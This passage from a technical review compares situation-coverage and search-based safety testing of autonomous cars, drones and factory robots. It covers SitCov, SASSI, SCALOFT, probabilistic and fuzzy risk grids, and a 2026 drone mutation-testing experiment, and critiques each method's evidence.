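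Their claim applies to even sampling in general, and SitCov's weighting rule is only one way to sample evenly. Testers who took the 12 conflict situations in turn would test each one eight or nine times in 100 runs, a more even spread than SitCov produced.

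## Guiding tests by failures or risk instead of coverage

SitCov chooses each test from its record of which bins it has used, regardless of whether the car crashed in earlier tests. In search-based testing, by contrast, an optimisation algorithm scores each finished test, often by how close the car came to an accident, and then makes new tests that resemble the high-scoring ones.

### How a search breeds new tests

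Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) used this approach in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution* to test ORCA-3D, an algorithm that steers drones away from each other. In each simulated encounter, one drone sets off on a fixed course and one to ten intruder drones fly into its path. Seven numbers describe each intruder, including its speed, its bearing and the time until the two drones are closest. An incident occurs if the first drone comes within 20 metres of an intruder both horizontally and vertically.

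Zou and colleagues wanted incidents that involve few drones, because they assumed that simpler encounters are more likely in real airspace. Each encounter therefore gets two scores:

- Danger is 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the distance in metres by which the drones stayed outside the 20-metre limits at their closest. If they passed 23 metres apart horizontally and 21 metres apart vertically, *p* is 3 + 1 = 4 and the score is 0.2. An incident makes *p* zero and gives the maximum score of 1.
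- Simplicity is 1 − (*n* − 2)/9, where *n* is the number of drones. Two drones score 1 and eleven score 0.

The search then takes these steps:

1. It generates a set of random encounters and simulates them.
2. It ranks them. One encounter beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
3. It stores the best in an archive and picks parents from it, favouring those with high ranks.
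4. It breeds new encounters by swapping intruders between parents, removing some intruders and slightly changing the numbers that describe others.
5. It simulates the new encounters, ranks them together with the archive and repeats the process until it runs out of time or reaches a set number of rounds.

This depends on a graded danger score. If the score recorded only incidents, every encounter before the first incident would score zero, and the algorithm could not use it to distinguish a near miss from a wide one.

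For comparison, Zou and colleagues also simulated 500,000 random encounters, none of which produced an incident. The search did find incidents, and they concluded that it was more efficient. Tahir and Alexander did not use the search in SitCov, but they later borrowed an idea from how Zou sets up encounters. Zou's encounters aim each intruder at a closest point of approach to the first drone, and this inspired the collision points where SitCov's two vehicles should meet.

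### SASSI: searching for hazards around a factory robot

Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, tried search on a robot arm that carries small metal parts from a bench to a spot welder. In the real factory cell, a cage keeps the operator away from the arm. In the simulation, they removed the cage and relied on a sensor that stops the arm when somebody enters. Each test sets the positions of the arm and the operator, and whether the arm's speed is restricted.

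A safety analysis supplied the events to look for. Three were hazards: the arm breaks its speed limit, it moves too fast near a person or object, or there is a collision. Two were "unsafe control actions", which do no harm themselves but may lead to it: the arm moves while something obstructs the cell, or it stops before reaching its target. For each event, the software calculates a value from 0 (did not occur) to 1 (occurred), with values in between for near misses. The score for a test is:

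10 × (sum of the three hazard values) + (sum of the two unsafe action values)

The maximum is 10 × 3 + 2 = 32. If the arm moves through an obstructed cell and hits the operator, but nothing else goes wrong, the test scores 11.

Lesage and Alexander ran six campaigns of 1,000 tests each. One chose tests at random. Two used a genetic algorithm to raise or lower the score, breeding tests much as Zou's search does. The other three used quality-diversity search, which sorts tests into categories and keeps the best in each to avoid collecting many versions of the same failure.

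| Method | Pair coverage | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.82% | 1 | 32 |
| Genetic, lowering the score | 54.10% | 1 | 31 |
| Genetic, raising the score | 54.69% | 1 | 32 |
| Quality-diversity | 54.82% | 1 | 32 |
| Quality-diversity, arm's safety stop removed | 54.96% | 14.64 | 32 |
| Quality-diversity, no values between 0 and 1 | 54.82% | 0 | 31 |

Pair coverage here is based on conditions such as "the arm is moving" and "the operator is in the cell". Any two conditions can combine in four ways (both true, both false, or either one true alone), and pair coverage is the percentage of these combinations, across all pairs, that occurred. It cannot reach 100% because some combinations are impossible, such as the operator being at the bench and the welder at once.

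Random testing did about as well as the searches, and all six campaigns triggered all five events. Lesage and Alexander explain that their setup was too prone to hazards to provide a fair test. Together with Zou's half a million harmless encounters, this suggests that search is most useful when failures are rare. Like the factory robot, the York test cars failed often, crashing in about 30% of tests without a seeded fault, so a search might not have beaten random testing on them either.

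The study was still useful for finding problems. By looking at one test from each category, Lesage and Alexander noticed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit the operator. But random testing reached the same six categories, so sorting the tests into categories may have helped more than the search did.

They also found that hazards could occur without either of the unsafe actions they had expected to precede them. In some tests, the operator collided with a stationary arm. Their safety analysis had listed no unsafe action for the operator's movements, so scoring only unsafe actions would not have guided a search toward these collisions.

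### Finding failures and showing thoroughness

Proma and Alexander object that SASSI guides tests by a measure of safety problems instead of situation coverage. Developers need evidence for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, but they argue that SASSI's results would not support any particular degree of confidence that the testing was thorough. Proma and Alexander think this is probably true of any method that scores tests by "failure badness".

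The objection matters most when a search finds no failures. A search concentrates on tests like the worst ones it has found so far, so it may leave large parts of the situation space untested. Its results also cannot give a normal failure rate, because it favours tests that are likely to fail.

But testers can measure the coverage of a search after running it, as Lesage and Alexander did with their pairs of conditions. Alexander and colleagues suggested in 2015 that situation coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests generated by other means. Testers could search for failures, see which cells the search missed, and test those separately. This would answer much of the objection, although a test in one cell is informative about the rest of that cell only as far as the uniformity hypothesis holds.

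One objection to searching for difficult situations, made in the 2015 report, is that testers do not always know what is difficult. This objection is strong against a search that uses a fixed measure of difficulty, such as the number of junctions on a route, but weaker against Zou's search or SASSI, which score what happened during the run. Their users need to recognise an accident or a near miss, but they don't need to know beforehand which conditions will cause one.

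Users of simulation-based search have to decide which conditions can vary. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that they generally choose these themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. A search will miss any condition they leave out, just as a coverage-guided generator will.

Tahir and Alexander proposed guiding tests by both coverage and failures, but did not build this. SitCov would calculate the car's failure rate for each bin, and its weighted draw would favour bins with high rates instead of neglected ones. They also suggested using machine learning to find the combinations of weather and junction situation that cause the most failures, which separate weights for each bin cannot do.

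In their experiment, weighting by failure rate would have sent most tests to the four conflict situations where the car crashed most. Developers would learn more about weaknesses they had already found, but would lose the even sampling that Tahir and Alexander considered SitCov's benefit. If the weights were strictly proportional to the failure rates, SitCov would never again test the conflict situation that the car passed in all 12 tests. A car that fails 22% of the time in a situation would still pass all 12 tests about one time in 20, so some tests should still go to situations that look safe.

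No published study appears to compare situation coverage with search on the same car. The closest, co-written by Wotawa and cited in *CORTEX-AVD* (2025), compares search with combinatorial testing on automated driving systems. Combinatorial testing covers combinations of values, which SitCov does not track, so even a clear result for combinatorial testing would not show how SitCov compares with search.

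### SCALOFT's grid of 32 situations

Proma's next project with Alexander concerned drones that survey underground mines. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, used a simulated mine that researchers had built from laser scans of a replica in a laboratory. The drone must avoid collisions, and must slow down when it detects a person nearby. Five yes-or-no factors define the situation space:

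- whether the mission requires turning a corner
- whether there is an obstacle on the path
- whether any waypoint is near a wall
- whether the mine is completely dark
- whether a person is present

These combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. SCALOFT records full combinations, so it avoids SitCov's problem of covering every bin while missing most of the cells. But it picks situations at random and then marks them in the grid, so it measures coverage without using it to choose tests. On average, 32 random runs would fill about 64% of the grid, and filling all of it would take about 130 runs, compared with 32 if testers ran each combination once.

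Proma and colleagues define the coverage percentage as the number of situations tested divided by the number *generated*. If the drone flies every situation the program generates, the percentage is already 100% after the first flight. The sensible denominator is the 32 possible situations, which the software also records. Proma and colleagues report no coverage figure under either definition.

In *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*, Proma (2025) plans to replace the percentage with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Testers could use it to compare the actual spread of tests with an even one. An even spread over all 32 situations would give 0, an even spread over only 16 of them would give 1 bit, and putting every test in one situation would give 5 bits. Proma had not yet implemented or tested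 this.

To evaluate SCALOFT, the researchers seeded three faults, which they chose using guidewords from HAZOP, an established hazard analysis method in which engineers ask what would happen if, for example, something came late or there were more of it. A three-second delay in detecting people kept the drone from slowing down in time. A false collision alarm every 20 seconds led it to hit a wall. A looser test for whether it had reached a waypoint made it navigate wrongly and crash. SCALOFT detected a safety violation in each case.

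This is a more systematic way to choose faults than the car experiments used. Also, the delay in detecting people can matter only when a person is present, so it tests situation coverage better than a fault that could show up anywhere. But the experiment did not compare the grid with another method, so it cannot show whether the grid helped. Half of the 32 situations are dark, and the drone also crashed without a seeded fault when it hit a bar in total darkness.

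### Adding probabilities to the grid

A grid treats each situation as fixed, but a situation can change during a run, such as when a person walks in. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adds such changes to a grid for a warehouse vehicle. The grid has 16 situations, which combine four yes-or-no factors: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether there is an obstacle, whether there is a person, and whether there is another robot.

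For each situation, they give the probability that in the next step the vehicle will stay in it, move to another or fail. When nothing is nearby, the vehicle has an 85% chance of staying in that situation, 6% of going through a door, 5% of meeting a robot, 3% of meeting a person and 1% of failing. A program called a model checker then calculates the chance of failure over several steps.

The vehicle has a 20% chance of failing in fewer than ten steps when it starts with nothing nearby. If its risk stayed at 1% per step, that chance would be about 9%. The difference comes from the vehicle moving into more dangerous situations, and a plain coverage grid would not show these moves.

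The chance of failure ranges from 11% to 44%, depending on the starting situation. It is highest when only another robot is nearby, and lowest when an obstacle, a person and another robot are all present. The paper does not give the number of tests behind these figures, so they may not be reliable enough to draw conclusions from. If they are right, adding hazards does not always add risk, and testers who relied on intuition could easily choose the wrong situations.

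The model also leaves out situations that nobody has observed in testing. In their example, the researchers assume that nobody has observed the four situations in which the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle present. The calculated risks therefore cover only 12 of the 16 situations in the grid, or 75%, and ignore any danger in the other four. Coverage is useful here because it shows this omission.

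### Scoring risk with fuzzy logic

With a larger grid, testers need a way to decide what to test first. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026), which Alexander co-wrote, used fuzzy logic to rank conditions in a mine. Fuzzy logic allows a tunnel to be partly narrow, where ordinary logic would class it as either narrow or not, so a slight change in width does not suddenly move it from medium to high risk. The gradual scale moved many test cases from high to medium risk, which leaves fewer to test first.

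The scores come from rules that represent experts' knowledge, for example that poor light and a narrow tunnel together make flying more dangerous. The 2015 reply about difficulty applies most directly here. SASSI scores a test afterwards, based on what the robot did, whereas the fuzzy rules score a situation before the drone has flown in it. The rules can therefore direct tests only towards dangers that experts already recognise.

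### The October 2026 drone experiment

Proma then tested whether choosing situations by this score reveals more faults. The experiment used five mutants, which are versions of the drone's control software with deliberate errors. Each mutant flew ten tests in random situations and ten in situations with a risk score above 0.7. The table shows how many tests detected each mutant.

| Error in the software | Random | Risk-guided |
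|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Boundary of a control threshold | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stored state or assigned value | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conditional logic | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic and state together | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, unlike the small differences in the car experiments. But 96% and 24% are shares of test runs, not of faults. Random testing detected four of the five mutants at least once, and risk-guided testing detected all five. Risk-guided testing would still save time, because a developer would usually need only one run to notice a fault.

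More seriously, Proma reports no tests of the unaltered software. In mutation testing, a test normally "kills" a mutant by producing a different result from the original program, and without the original's results there is nothing to compare the mutants with. Proma also does not define a kill. If it means any safety violation, some of the 48 may be background failures like those in the car studies. Dark, narrow tunnels count as risky under the rules, and SCALOFT's unaltered drone had already crashed in the dark.

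The results fit this explanation. Risk-guided tests detected every mutant nine or ten times out of ten, which would happen if the conditions alone made the drone crash, but also if difficult conditions reliably exposed all five errors. Random tests never detected the fifth mutant, which suggests that the drone does not often fail in random situations, but it could still fail in most high-risk ones if those are uncommon. Flying the unaltered drone through the same high-risk situations would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

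Proma concludes that the risk score "correlates strongly" with situations where the drone tends to fail. The experiment compares high-risk situations with a random mixture, so it cannot show whether failures rise steadily with the score. It also cannot show whether fuzzy logic is better than a simpler rule, such as always testing in dark, narrow tunnels.

Proma also did not include tests that cover the situation space evenly. Such tests would probably have done little better than randomly chosen ones on this measure, because many of them would also take place in wide, well-lit tunnels. But they could reveal an error that makes the drone crash only in such a tunnel. The risk-guided tests can never reveal it, because the 0.7 threshold excludes any situation that the rules rate as safe.
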